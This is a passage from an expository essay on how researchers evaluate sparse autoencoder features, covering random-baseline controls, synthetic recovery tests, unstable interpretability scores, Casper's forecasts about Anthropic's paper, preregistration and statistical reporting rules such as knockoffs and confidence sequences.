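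The two papers used different controls, which explains why trained autoencoders beat random ones on every test in Chanin's audit but barely beat them in Korznikov and colleagues' headline figures. Korznikov and colleagues froze one part of an autoencoder and let the rest adapt during training, so their comparison measures how much a score depends on learning that part. Nothing could adapt in Chanin's copies, so his comparison shows whether a test can detect that a part is wrong. The two intact autoencoders scored about the same in causal editing. Random directions scored 0.55 there with an encoder trained to use them, while shuffled directions scored 0.29 with an encoder trained for a different arrangement.

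Together, the papers also explain the most striking headline figure, the interpretability score of 0.87 (0.88 in the body of the paper). It comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder learned freely. Chanin's shuffled copy shows that this score doesn't depend on the decoder, so restricting the decoder could lower it only indirectly, by making the encoder learn worse features. When the encoder was random, interpretability was lower in both studies. It fell from 0.790 to 0.694 in Chanin's, and in Korznikov and colleagues' only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. The claim that random baselines are as interpretable as trained autoencoders is therefore true only if the random part doesn't affect the score directly.

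The interpretability comparison also used a single run with 200 features per autoencoder. In Chanin's audit, scores from samples of 200 features had a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs. By his rule of thumb, two single runs must differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be reliable. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 could therefore be noise, or the true gap could be twice as large.

### Tests where the right answer is known

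Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained autoencoders with 3,200 features and counted a true direction as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

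When all directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered almost none of them, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others recovered between 7 and 9 percent.

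The paper now presents this exception differently. The first version, from February 2026, put the TopK results in an appendix, and its conclusion said that sparse autoencoders recovered "only 9% of true features". The current abstract says that three out of four designs recover 7 to 9 percent. The current version also adds significance tests, a protocol for using the baselines and results on more realistic artificial data, where TopK again recovered features best. The artificial test therefore counts against particular designs more than against sparse autoencoders in general. On real activations, though, the TopK baselines were about as competitive with full training as the baselines for the other designs.

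Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and checked whether those that recovered the features better also got better benchmark scores. Spurious correlation removal had detected both of his damaged copies, but here it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features switched off, its rank correlation with true quality was −0.64. Probing had missed the shuffled decoder, yet its correlation with true quality reached 0.87 on some tasks. A random control can therefore show that a test ignores part of the autoencoder, but a test that detects severe damage may still be bad at ranking dictionaries that work. Chanin could not include the interpretability score in this comparison, because artificial features have no texts to base a label on.

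### Which features count, and how much?

An average also depends on how much weight each feature gets. Most studies draw features uniformly, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires once in ten tokens. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has argued for weighting features by how often they fire, which better reflects what a person sees when looking at a text's active features.

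The two averages can be far apart. Imagine a dictionary with 950 clear features that score 0.9 and each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens, and 50 unclear ones that score 0.5 and each fire on 20 percent. The uniform average is 0.88. But on a typical token about one clear feature and ten unclear ones are active, so the weighted average is only

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.5}{0.95 + 10} \approx 0.53$$

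Weighting can also make a dictionary look better. In Korznikov and colleagues' uneven artificial data, the most common direction was active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000, a range of 4.3 powers of ten. The autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the common ones. If a dictionary recovers exactly the most common fraction $q$ of the directions, these account for roughly

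$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all the occurrences. For $q = 0.09$ this is 59 percent, and for TopK's 0.43 it is almost 99 percent. So the same dictionary can miss 91 percent of the true features and still capture more than half of what is active at any moment. Someone who wants to know what a model is mostly doing should care about the second number. Someone who is looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour should care about the first.

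Results also depend on where in the text researchers measure a feature, as Kantamneni and colleagues found when they measured features over the whole text instead of only at the last token.

### How stable is the score itself?

Even with the features and their weights fixed, a research team still has to choose the texts, the passages shown to the language model and the language model that writes the labels. A study from July 2026 by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these choices matter. They scored about 250 features at a time from dictionaries for a small and a medium-sized model, changing one choice at a time. For each choice they calculated

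$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within a feature}}$$

This is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score when the choice changes, and close to 0 if a feature's two scores are no more alike than the scores of two different features.

Rewording a label made little difference to the simulation score, with values of 0.86 and 0.93 for the two models. But when van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random set of example passages from the same texts, these values fell to about zero. Detection did only slightly better (0.18 and 0.07). Fuzzing did best with new passages (0.35 and 0.16), but was unreliable even when only the label's wording changed (0.24 and 0.27).

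This matters for anyone who uses the score to pick individual features. Two random sets of ten features out of 250 would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw of passages shared about that many, or fewer, with the ten best on another. With such a pipeline, showing "the ten features with the highest interpretability scores" is close to picking at random, although the rule sounds objective. Noise may also partly explain why Wang and colleagues found that their most interpretable features were not the best for steering, since noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them.

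The draw of passages affects average scores less than the scores of single features. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in the pipeline rather than in the autoencoders, because the four pipeline choices together cause more variation than the autoencoder design does. On the smaller model, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores, and the design for less than 7 percent. But these percentages are for the scores of single features. If redrawing the passages shifts each feature's score by 0.2 in a random direction, it shifts the average of 250 features by only about $0.2 / \sqrt{250}$, or 0.013.

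The choice of texts is a bigger problem for averages, because it can shift all the scores in the same direction. On the smaller model, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 over four collections of text, while the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. Some of this variation is legitimate, since a feature for ordinary prose rarely activates on computer code. But an average score of 0.70 on one collection doesn't show that a dictionary is better than one that scored 0.60 on a different collection.

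Fuzzing is also the main measure in Heap and colleagues' study of random networks. Its instability does not invalidate their averages over 100 features, and their noise control shows it can detect a large difference. But a noisy measure makes different things look more alike, so the true gap between trained and random networks could be somewhat wider than the measured gap.

### Training the dictionary again

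A good average score also doesn't show whether the same features would appear if someone trained the autoencoder again. Training starts from random weights, which depend on the seed. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that runs identical except for the seed shared only about 30 percent of their features. Two dictionaries could therefore have the same average scores but consist mostly of different features.

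The other 70 percent could still be meaningful. Suppose a model has three million concepts that are equally easy to learn, and each dictionary has room for a random million of them. Every feature would be real, but only about a third of the features in one dictionary would appear in the other. The low overlap does show that a dictionary of this kind isn't the definitive list of a model's concepts. It also limits what we can conclude from a showcase feature, because the next run might not contain it. A feature that returns in every run is better evidence of something in the model or its data, but an artefact of the training method can also return every time, as the supposedly chat-specific crosscoder features did.

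Song and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that researchers should prioritize such consistency, and propose a score for it. The score matches the features of two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, and averages the similarity of the pairs. It needs neither labels nor a language model as judge, so it avoids most of the pipeline choices that make interpretability scores unstable. But it can mislead, since two runs with the same frozen random decoder would agree perfectly.

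The seed can also decide which autoencoder design seems best. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each and tracked 34 measures during training. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants. Four of these measured reconstruction, two were versions of the 113-task probing test, and one was from causal editing. The automated interpretability score was not among the seven. On several of the other 27, including the SAEBench version of single-feature probing, a different variant scored best with each seed.

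## Can predictions and plans written in advance help?

If a new sample of passages or a new seed can change which features or designs look best, researchers who see the results before choosing can settle on a favourable combination without noticing. Writing down plans or predictions beforehand makes this harder. Researchers can commit to a plan for their own study, which restricts what they can do with the results. Outsiders can also forecast what the study will contain, but a forecast doesn't restrict the researchers.

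In preregistration, researchers publish their plan before they know the results, so readers can see what changed from the plan. A registered report adds peer review. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, a newsletter about null results in neuroscience, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the findings whatever they are. This removes much of the pressure to get a positive result. The journal *Cortex* was the first to offer registered reports, in 2013.

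### Ten predictions about one paper

Stephen Casper, who accused *Scaling Monosemanticity* of cherry-picking, had published ten predictions about it on 5 May 2024, before its release later that month. In *EIS XIII* he judged that the first three had come true and the other seven had not. He then scored the paper, giving it $1 - p$ points for each prediction that came true and $-p$ points for each that did not, where $p$ was the probability he had given that prediction.

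| Prediction | Probability | Achieved? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check by eye what activates features | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Steering with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through features that beats methods like LoRA | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| A model loses unforeseen abilities while the autoencoder is active | 20% | No | −0.20 |
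| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a flaw that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detecting anomalies without examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Training the model to withstand disturbed features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Making arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the features | 5% | No | −0.05 |

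The third item, for example, added $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$ points, and the sixth subtracted 0.25. The total is −0.74, so Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed expectations.

The total score is always the number of items achieved minus the sum of Casper's probabilities for all the items, here $3 - 3.74$. It therefore measures the paper against one person's forecast, and a more optimistic forecaster would have given the same paper a lower score. A shortfall of 0.74 is unremarkable, since the standard deviation of the score would be about 1.02 if the items were independent. On the same assumption, the exact result Casper reported, with the first three items achieved and nothing else, had a probability of about 25 percent by his numbers, and no other combination was more likely.

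The predictions were very good forecasts. Everything he had given more than a 50 percent chance happened, and nothing else did. The average squared difference between his probabilities and the outcomes (1 for yes, 0 for no) is 0.022, while someone who answered 50 percent throughout would get 0.25. The forecasts also show that he expected hand-picked demonstrations before he read the paper, so he didn't invent that criticism afterward.

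But Casper judged the outcomes himself, and with so few items a single judgement matters a lot. The Manifold forecasting question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* quotes the original wording. The sixth prediction was about finding and manually fixing a harmful behaviour, followed by a comment that the fix would have to be competitive with other methods to be useful. When he graded the paper, Casper treated competitiveness as part of the prediction. His verdict may well be right under either reading, but if a more lenient judge had counted the item as achieved, the total would have been +0.26 instead of −0.74.

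### Forecasts about the next paper and the next year

In October 2024, Casper published eight new predictions about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This time every prediction included the condition that the method be competitive with suitable baselines.

| Prediction, each in competition with suitable baselines | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 60% |
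| Finding new inputs that make the model misbehave | 20% |
| Detecting anomalies | 20% |
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that was not in the training data | 15% |
| Fine-tuning through features | 15% |
| Making arbitrary edits | 15% |
| Attacking or training the model through its features | 10% |
| Making the model robust to harmful behaviours not in the training data | 10% |

The probabilities add up to 165 percent, so he expected an average of 1.65 successes. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that this was far too high, at least for a paper from his team, because a good result on any one item would probably become its own paper. The next paper might also report negative results, test the method scientifically without applying it, or describe an application that wasn't on the list. The outcome would depend on what a team happened to put into one publication, so Shah recommended asking what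 would happen by a fixed date.

The scoring rule supports his objection. If the next paper solved one of the eight problems convincingly and attempted none of the others, it would score $1 - 1.65 = -0.65$, hardly better than *Scaling Monosemanticity*, although it would have done what Casper had been asking for. A careful paper of negative results would score −1.65. Casper thought 1.65 successes was a reasonable expectation, but he promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well. Another commenter defended him, saying he obviously meant the next *big* paper, but added that a forecast without a date isn't very informative, because it can't be wrong until such a paper appears.

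The question on Manifold was whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the original ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved No. Three items had already happened, so a Yes required five of the seven harder ones within a year. The No is compatible with anything from no progress to four more successes. The person who ran the question presumed that the eight had not happened and gave others a short time to argue otherwise.

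Neel Nanda set a lower bar on Metaculus, another forecasting site, by asking whether sparse autoencoders, or a similar method, would beat baselines on a practical task within the next year. In October 2024 the forecast was 63 percent, which Casper called surprisingly low. The negative results on probing from two projects Nanda worked on appeared a few months later. They were evidence against a Yes but could not settle the question, since one convincing success on a different task would have been enough for a Yes.

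Such forecasts are useful mainly because they record what people expected. Casper was one of the method's best-known critics, yet between May and October he raised his probability for fixing a known harmful behaviour from 25 to 60 percent, even though the new version of the prediction was harder to satisfy. Without the written numbers, people could easily remember him as sceptical throughout.

A forecast doesn't show how researchers got their results. Casper's second prediction would have come true and earned the paper the same 0.05 points whether Anthropic tried five prompts or five thousand before publishing a steering example. Only the people who ran the experiments can say how many they ran, so a remedy for undisclosed attempts has to involve them.

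### A registry for AI safety experiments

Aaron Scher sketched one such remedy in the forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans to a registry linked to a journal, which would guarantee publication even if the results were negative or neutral. Others could then avoid repeating failed experiments. Scher also suggested that automated researchers could one day combine thousands of small results that no person would have time to read.

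Scher lists more problems than benefits for the registry. A failed experiment is weak evidence against a technique if the researchers were incompetent, so somebody would have to check quality, and the people best able to do that have better uses for their time. Companies would keep some work private. Listing dangerous research would draw attention to it, and leaving it out would create a visible gap. Scher concludes that the registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea", given its drawbacks and its chances of success. He prefers smaller measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public support from well-known researchers.

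For sparse autoencoders, the worry about competence seems the most serious. DeepMind's result on harmful intent is informative because the team first tried to improve the dictionaries. Without such attempts, a registry of failures would be hard to interpret. The worry about danger matters less here, since a list of features that failed to steer a small open model is unlikely to help anyone do harm. Scher's easier measures would get more failures published, but they can't replace a plan because they wouldn't commit researchers to anything in advance.

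### Plans for prediction and for experiments on language models

Machine learning researchers guard against fooling themselves by testing the final model on data they have kept aside. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this isn't enough, because researchers can also choose an easy version of the problem. For example, they may want to predict how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicts only whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be right almost 100 percent of the time, because few posts are shared that often. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35 percent of the variance. A researcher who tries both may publish only the first result and present it as a success.

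They propose registering in two stages. Before training any model, researchers write down the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After developing the model but before testing it, they record the final method and its settings, any changes to the first plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

Hofman and colleagues tried this out with six PhD students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers and could choose from 12 outcome variables. The team had shuffled the outcomes in the data that the students saw beforehand, so the students could examine each variable but not find out which ones were related. Five of the six students saw benefits in the procedure. But when the team asked what they would do if the test result were disappointing, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data.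 Six students are too few to show how common this is, but these three had just used a procedure designed to prevent it.

Registering in two stages would suit steering studies well, since researchers often can't know in advance which features or coefficients to use. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose groups of features by how well each group steered on the test set. A second registration just before the test would have required them to name one group before seeing the results.

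Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, makes a similar case for studies that treat language models like participants in psychology experiments. Experiments on people leave researchers many choices, but each extra attempt takes time and money. Ordinary machine learning benchmarks take little time or money to rerun, but the test is fixed. Experiments on language models leave many choices and are also easy to rerun, so researchers can easily try many versions until one works. The same is true of steering demonstrations, especially when researchers have an interface for trying out features.

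To illustrate the danger, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as proof that the effect was robust.

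Her template asks for the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for discarding answers and the instructions given to any language model that judges the results. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while preparing the study. They may adjust the design along the way if they state the rule for doing so beforehand. One of her examples is to switch to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90 percent. To show that a result holds for several models, they must name all the models first and report the results for every one.

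### A plan that changed seven times

Some sparse autoencoder researchers have written their plans in advance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen preregistered their rule for finding features that switch a model's behaviour, which is why readers know that it mostly failed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) is a more detailed example because it lists each departure from its written plan.

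One of its experiments tests whether a feature that fires before a certain word also helps the model predict that word. The team trained autoencoders on four layers of two small Pythia models. For each feature, it found the next token that was most over-represented where the feature fired. It then took the 150 features with the strongest such associations from each autoencoder, 600 in total, and removed each one's contribution to see whether predictions got worse. A feature passed if removing it harmed predictions of its own token and harmed them clearly more than other predictions. If $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in loss for that token and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the increase elsewhere, the requirement was

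$$\frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}} > 1.96$$

As controls, the team used features that fired about as often and as strongly but were associated with different tokens.

The team committed its plan to its own repository on 1 September 2026, before the first run with matched controls. The plan named the difference in pass rates between selected features and controls as the main result, and stated that the team would withdraw its claim if the confidence interval for this difference included zero. Few papers in the field state so clearly what would count against them. However, a file in a team's own repository is weaker evidence than an entry in a public registry, because whoever commits the file can set the date. It counts as preregistration only if other people could see it at the time.

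In the first run, 46 percent of the selected features and 7 percent of the controls passed. After seeing these results, the team made seven changes. Some were clear improvements, such as choosing a feature's token on one part of the data and testing it on another. The team also changed the token from the one on which the feature fires to the one that follows, and replaced the single control per feature with three, using the majority result. In the final version, 45 percent of the selected features and 0.5 percent of the controls passed. The majority rule explains part of the drop for the controls, since their rate is 2 percent if only the first control counts.

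The last change concerns 191 features that the team could not test properly because their token was too rare in the final part of the data. Another four had no suitable control. The team left out all 195, as the plan's exclusion rule required for the rare ones, so the 45 percent refers to the other 405 features. The rate would be 31 percent if the 191 rare ones counted as failures, and about 63 percent if all 195 had passed. Leaving them out seems right, because a feature that nobody could test hasn't failed, and the excluded features had about the same strength of association as the others. But 118 of the 191, almost a fifth of the 600 features the team had selected, were associated with the "send" in "Townsend", which came up 140 times in a single article and never in the final part of the data.

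The plan protects one of the paper's two conclusions better than the other. The registered result was the difference between selected features and controls, which was large both before and after the changes. The paper also concludes that more than half of the strongly associated features lack support from the intervention. This depends on the pass rate itself, for which the plan set no condition. In a second test, the team activated features where they were normally inactive, and 65 percent passed. 70 percent passed at least one of the two tests. The team says the second test was not in the plan and had no matched controls. Readers can be confident that the associations mean something, but the share of features that fails depends a lot on the test.

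### Objections to planning ahead

Much of the research on sparse autoencoders is exploratory, and nobody can register a hypothesis about a feature they haven't found yet. Gundersen, a computer scientist who has written about registered reports in AI, agrees that these reports suit only studies that test a hypothesis. Vaccaro responds that exploration remains welcome as long as researchers label it. That works for sparse autoencoders, because a claim that some feature exists needs no plan. But by the time researchers make a claim about how often steering with a feature has the effect its label suggests, they have a hypothesis and could test it on features they haven't examined.

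Researchers also often depart from their plans. The psychologist Peter Clayson led an analysis of studies that measured electrical activity in the brain, The Transmitter reports. Of 92 preregistered studies that had led to published papers, only 15 followed their plans fully, and on average the papers matched 60 percent of what the researchers had registered. Clayson calls the results disheartening but doesn't suspect fraud. He thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes.

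These numbers are a good reason not to trust a paper just because it is preregistered, but a weaker reason not to preregister, since Clayson's team could count the departures only because the plans existed. The team had found 385 registered studies, of which 293 had not yet led to a paper. Some are probably still in progress and others may have been abandoned. Nobody can count how many planned sparse autoencoder studies have not led to a paper.

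Registered reports are slow because researchers must wait for reviewers before they begin. Gundersen adds that most AI conferences have one deadline and one round of review, and that researchers with a new idea want to publish before someone else does. In his survey, now several years old, none of the top twenty AI journals accepted registered reports. He still concludes that he cannot build a case against them. The delay is a good argument against requiring registered reports for everything, but it doesn't apply to ordinary preregistration, which involves no review. A company that wants people to rely on a method for safety could also accept a delay of a few months for the one study that matters most.

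Dishonest researchers could run the whole experiment first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro concedes that they can always lie, but expects a written record and shared outputs to make lying riskier. She also discusses John Horton and colleagues, who argue that preregistration works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions. They find it hard to see the benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make hidden attempts more likely, so a plan has to provide the restraint that high costs once did. Another objection is that sharing code is enough, since anyone can then cheaply rerun the experiment. Rerunning a published steering example is a good way to find out whether it works, but it won't show how many other prompts the researchers discarded, and shared code usually covers only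 the version that worked.

### A one-page plan for a steering study

Suppose a team wants to claim that most features in a public dictionary steer a model as their labels suggest. The following plan lets the team explore freely but prevents it from cherry-picking the result.

| Part of the plan | What the team writes down before the test |
|---|---|
| Claim | Most live features in this dictionary steer as their existing labels suggest |
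| Features | All that fire at least once per million tokens in a named collection of texts |
| Exploration | 200 random features, on which the team may try anything and counts its attempts |
| Settings | One rule for choosing the coefficient, 20 new prompts, and the judge's model and instructions |
| Test | 100 other random features, each steered once per prompt |
| Control | A random direction that changes the activations by the same amount, on the same prompts |
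| Success | A coherent answer expresses the label on at least 10 of 20 prompts, and on at least 5 more than with the control |
| Exclusions | None, and broken answers count as failures |
| Decision | The team makes the claim only if at least 60 of the 100 features succeed |
| Changes | The team lists every change, with the result under the original plan beside it |

The team files the plan after exploring but before it knows which 100 features it will test. To make cheating harder, it can pick them using a number generated after it files the plan, such as a lottery result. To know beforehand how the chosen features behave, the team would have had to secretly test a large part of the dictionary.

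The threshold of 60 comes from the formula used earlier for random samples. It is the smallest number of successes out of 100 for which the 95 percent range for the true share starts above 50 percent. If exactly half of the features worked, the team would reach 60 by luck about 3 percent of the time. If 70 percent worked, the team would reach it about 99 percent of the time. Without a fixed plan, a team could try ten combinations of settings and report the best result. If the ten results were independent, the chance of a false success would rise from about 3 percent to about 25 percent.

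Comparing each feature with a random direction exposes labels so vague that they fit almost any answer, since a feature with such a label would do no better than its control. Drawing the features at random prevents the team from testing only the clearest ones. The team could still register a narrower claim, for example about features with a high output score, and draw from those instead.

The test needs 4,000 answers, half with features and half with random directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen generated 12,000 to try out a single rule on one small model, so generating 4,000 is unlikely to be the obstacle.

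## What should a paper on sparse autoencoder features report?

Most papers on sparse autoencoders have no plan filed in advance, and exploratory ones usually can't have one. Researchers can still report how they chose their examples and what else they tried. Some of the proposed rules for this are specific to sparse autoencoders, and others apply to interpretability or AI research in general. Most of the rules require only a few sentences and some record-keeping, but some require a lot of extra computing.

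### The rules and the failures they would catch

*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) treats reporting as a separate part of rigour, because researchers can apply every method correctly and still mislead readers through their choice of results. It criticises leaving negative results unpublished and presenting unusually compelling examples of generative models' output, and it recommends preregistration and breaking results down by group. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists common mistakes in interpretability research, with a guideline for each. To prevent cherry-picking, it asks researchers to test on random samples or complete datasets and to report the negative cases.

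The table combines these proposals with others from earlier sections. It also marks the rules that follow from the evidence but that nobody seems to have proposed in this form.

| What to report | Failure it would catch | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample beside the chosen examples | Readers take showcase features for typical ones | Published: Lan and colleagues |
| The number of features, prompts and settings tried | A lucky output looks like a reliable effect | Published for prompts and models (Vaccaro), an inference for features |
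| Random controls | Meaningless features would pass the same test | Published: Korznikov and colleagues, Lan and colleagues |
| Strong baselines | A simpler method works as well | Published: Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Equal tuning and the same concepts for every method | The winner had more attempts or easier concepts | Inference from the steering comparisons |
| Several training seeds | The feature vanishes when someone retrains the dictionary | Published: Song and colleagues, Lan and colleagues |
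| How often a feature fires when its concept is present | The feature misses many cases that its label covers | Published: Lan and colleagues |
| Separate results for groups, such as rare and common features | A good average hides a group that fails | Published for AI in general (Olteanu and colleagues), an inference for features |
| Code, data and thresholds | Mistakes in the analysis | Published: Lan and colleagues |
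| The whole dictionary, with texts for every feature | The team left out features that would change the picture | Inference from what Bricken and colleagues did |

The number of features tried is probably the most useful item on the list, because it is missing from both Templeton and colleagues' steering examples and Ronge and colleagues' counterexamples.

Not every paper needs to follow every rule. Someone who claims only that a certain feature exists, for example, doesn't need a random sample or a comparison with another method.

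Reporting everything on this list would probably not have prevented the mistake about chat-specific crosscoder features. But because the earlier crosscoder's weights had been released, Minder and colleagues were able to check it as well as their own.

### A worked report

Suppose a small team has tested whether features steer a model as their labels suggest. The team and its numbers are invented. The results section could read as follows:

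> We steered 40 features drawn at random from the 11,000 live features of a public dictionary. We had chosen the steering coefficient beforehand by trying five values on 20 other features. A feature succeeded if at least six of its ten answers were coherent and fitted its label. Nine succeeded (22.5 percent, 95 percent interval 12 to 38 percent). We paired each feature with a random direction of the same size and judged both against the same label. Three of the 40 random directions succeeded (7.5 percent, interval 3 to 20 percent), one of them in a pair where the feature also succeeded. When we asked the model to write about the labelled topic instead, it succeeded for 36 of the 40 labels. The printed example is from the sailing feature, the best of the 40, which worked on all ten prompts. The median feature worked on two. We tested one dictionary and did not retrain it with other seeds.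 All 2,200 answers and our code are online.

Both intervals come from the formula used earlier for random samples. The report takes only two paragraphs to show that roughly three quarters of the features failed and that prompting did far better.

They can also check whether features beat random directions. In ten pairs of a feature and a random direction, only one of the two succeeded, and in eight of those pairs it was the feature. If features and random directions were equally good, a split of at least 8 to 2 in favour of the features would happen about 5.5 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. With twice as many pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 16 to 4, and the chance would fall to 0.6 percent. The team should test more features or say that the comparison is uncertain.

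Random directions succeeded three times in 40, so about three of the nine successes among the features may be due to luck, though the interval for random directions allows anything from one to eight. The team can report some evidence that features in this dictionary can steer the model, but it can't present all nine as features that do.

### How many of the discoveries are false?

This problem gets worse as the number of features grows. If a researcher tests all 32,768 features in a dictionary for a link with some behaviour, and each unrelated feature has a 5 percent chance of passing, about 1,640 will pass even if none of them has anything to do with the behaviour. Statisticians call the features that pass *discoveries*. The *false discovery rate* is the share of false ones among them, averaged over many imagined repetitions of the study:

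$$\text{FDR} = \text{average of } \frac{\text{false discoveries}}{\text{all discoveries}}$$

The share counts as zero in a repetition with no discoveries.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limited this rate with Model-X knockoffs. A *knockoff* is a fake version of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the real one. It is made without using the answers that the researcher wants to predict. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more useful than its knockoff for predicting those answers.

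The test was about sentiment. Enkhbayar ran the small model Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and recorded the features' activity in one layer. The procedure then had four steps:

1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activity, since the method needs more sentences than features.
2. Make a knockoff of each feature from the estimated correlations and random noise.
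3. Train one classifier on all 1,024 real and fake features to predict the sentiment. For each feature, subtract the size of the fake's weight from the size of the real one's. Call the difference $W$.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W \ge t} \le 0.1$$

and keep the features with $W$ of at least $t$.

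The last step works because a feature with nothing to add is interchangeable with its fake, so its $W$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values is therefore an estimate of how many large positive values are due to chance. Here the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a $W$ of −0.158 or less.

The guarantee depends on knowing the distribution of the features' activity. Enkhbayar approximated that distribution with a bell curve, which is a poor fit for features that are inactive most of the time. The feature with the third-highest $W$ was active on only 5 percent of the sentences, but a knockoff drawn from a bell curve is almost never exactly zero. The feature and its knockoff are therefore not interchangeable, and the true false discovery rate could be above 10 percent. Simulations with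 realistic sparse features could show how far above.

Even if the guarantee holds exactly, it only limits the average share of false discoveries across studies. Enkhbayar is therefore wrong to write that researchers could report that at most 10 percent of the 129 discoveries are false. A method that gets half of its discoveries wrong in one study out of five, and none in the other four, also has a false discovery rate of 10 percent. In addition, the fakes contain random noise, so a second run would select a somewhat different set, and Enkhbayar used only one seed.

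Enkhbayar has even weaker grounds for concluding that the other 383 features, or 75 percent, represent noise or spurious correlations. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, and it can reject a good feature because another one contains the same information. It would also reject a perfect feature for sailing, because sailing has nothing to do with whether a review is positive. The title's question about which features are "real" is therefore misleading, since the method finds features that help to predict one particular thing.

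Knockoffs also find only associations, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. Guo and colleagues point out that controlling selection errors this way does not test the effect of an intervention. A team writing a steering paper could use knockoffs to narrow down the candidate features, but it would still have to steer with those features.

### Checking the results before the study is over

Researchers usually check their results as they add prompts, and may stop when they like what they see. An ordinary 95 percent interval misses the true value 5 percent of the time if they compute it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Computing it after every batch raises the chance that at least one of the intervals misses.

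Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a safeguard for experiments that change a model's internal activity. The researcher must first state the collection of inputs, the interventions and how often to use each of them, and a score between 0 and 1. Together these define an average score over all those inputs and interventions. The researcher then computes a *confidence sequence*, which gives an interval after every trial. With 95 percent probability, all of these intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can safely stop at any point.

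The simplest version divides the permitted 5 percent of error among all possible stopping points. After $n$ trials, the allowance and the interval's half-width are

$$\delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

The allowances add up to 0.05 however long the experiment runs, but the intervals are wide. After 100 trials, the half-width is 0.26, compared with 0.14 for an interval of the same type that the researcher may compute only once.

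A better version uses imaginary bets. To test whether the true average could be $m$, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets against it. After each score $B$, the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda (B - m)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the gambler sets before seeing the score. If the true average really is $m$, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. So whenever the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the researcher can rule out $m$.

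Suppose someone claims that a feature steers successfully half the time, but every attempt succeeds. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the money grows by a factor of 1.25 each time and passes 20 dollars at the 14th success. A researcher who tests 40 features has 40 chances of being wrong, so Asiaee would require stronger evidence for each. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by 40, which raises the target from 20 to 800 dollars. The gambler then needs 30 successes in a row instead of 14, so the correction only about doubles the number of trials per feature.

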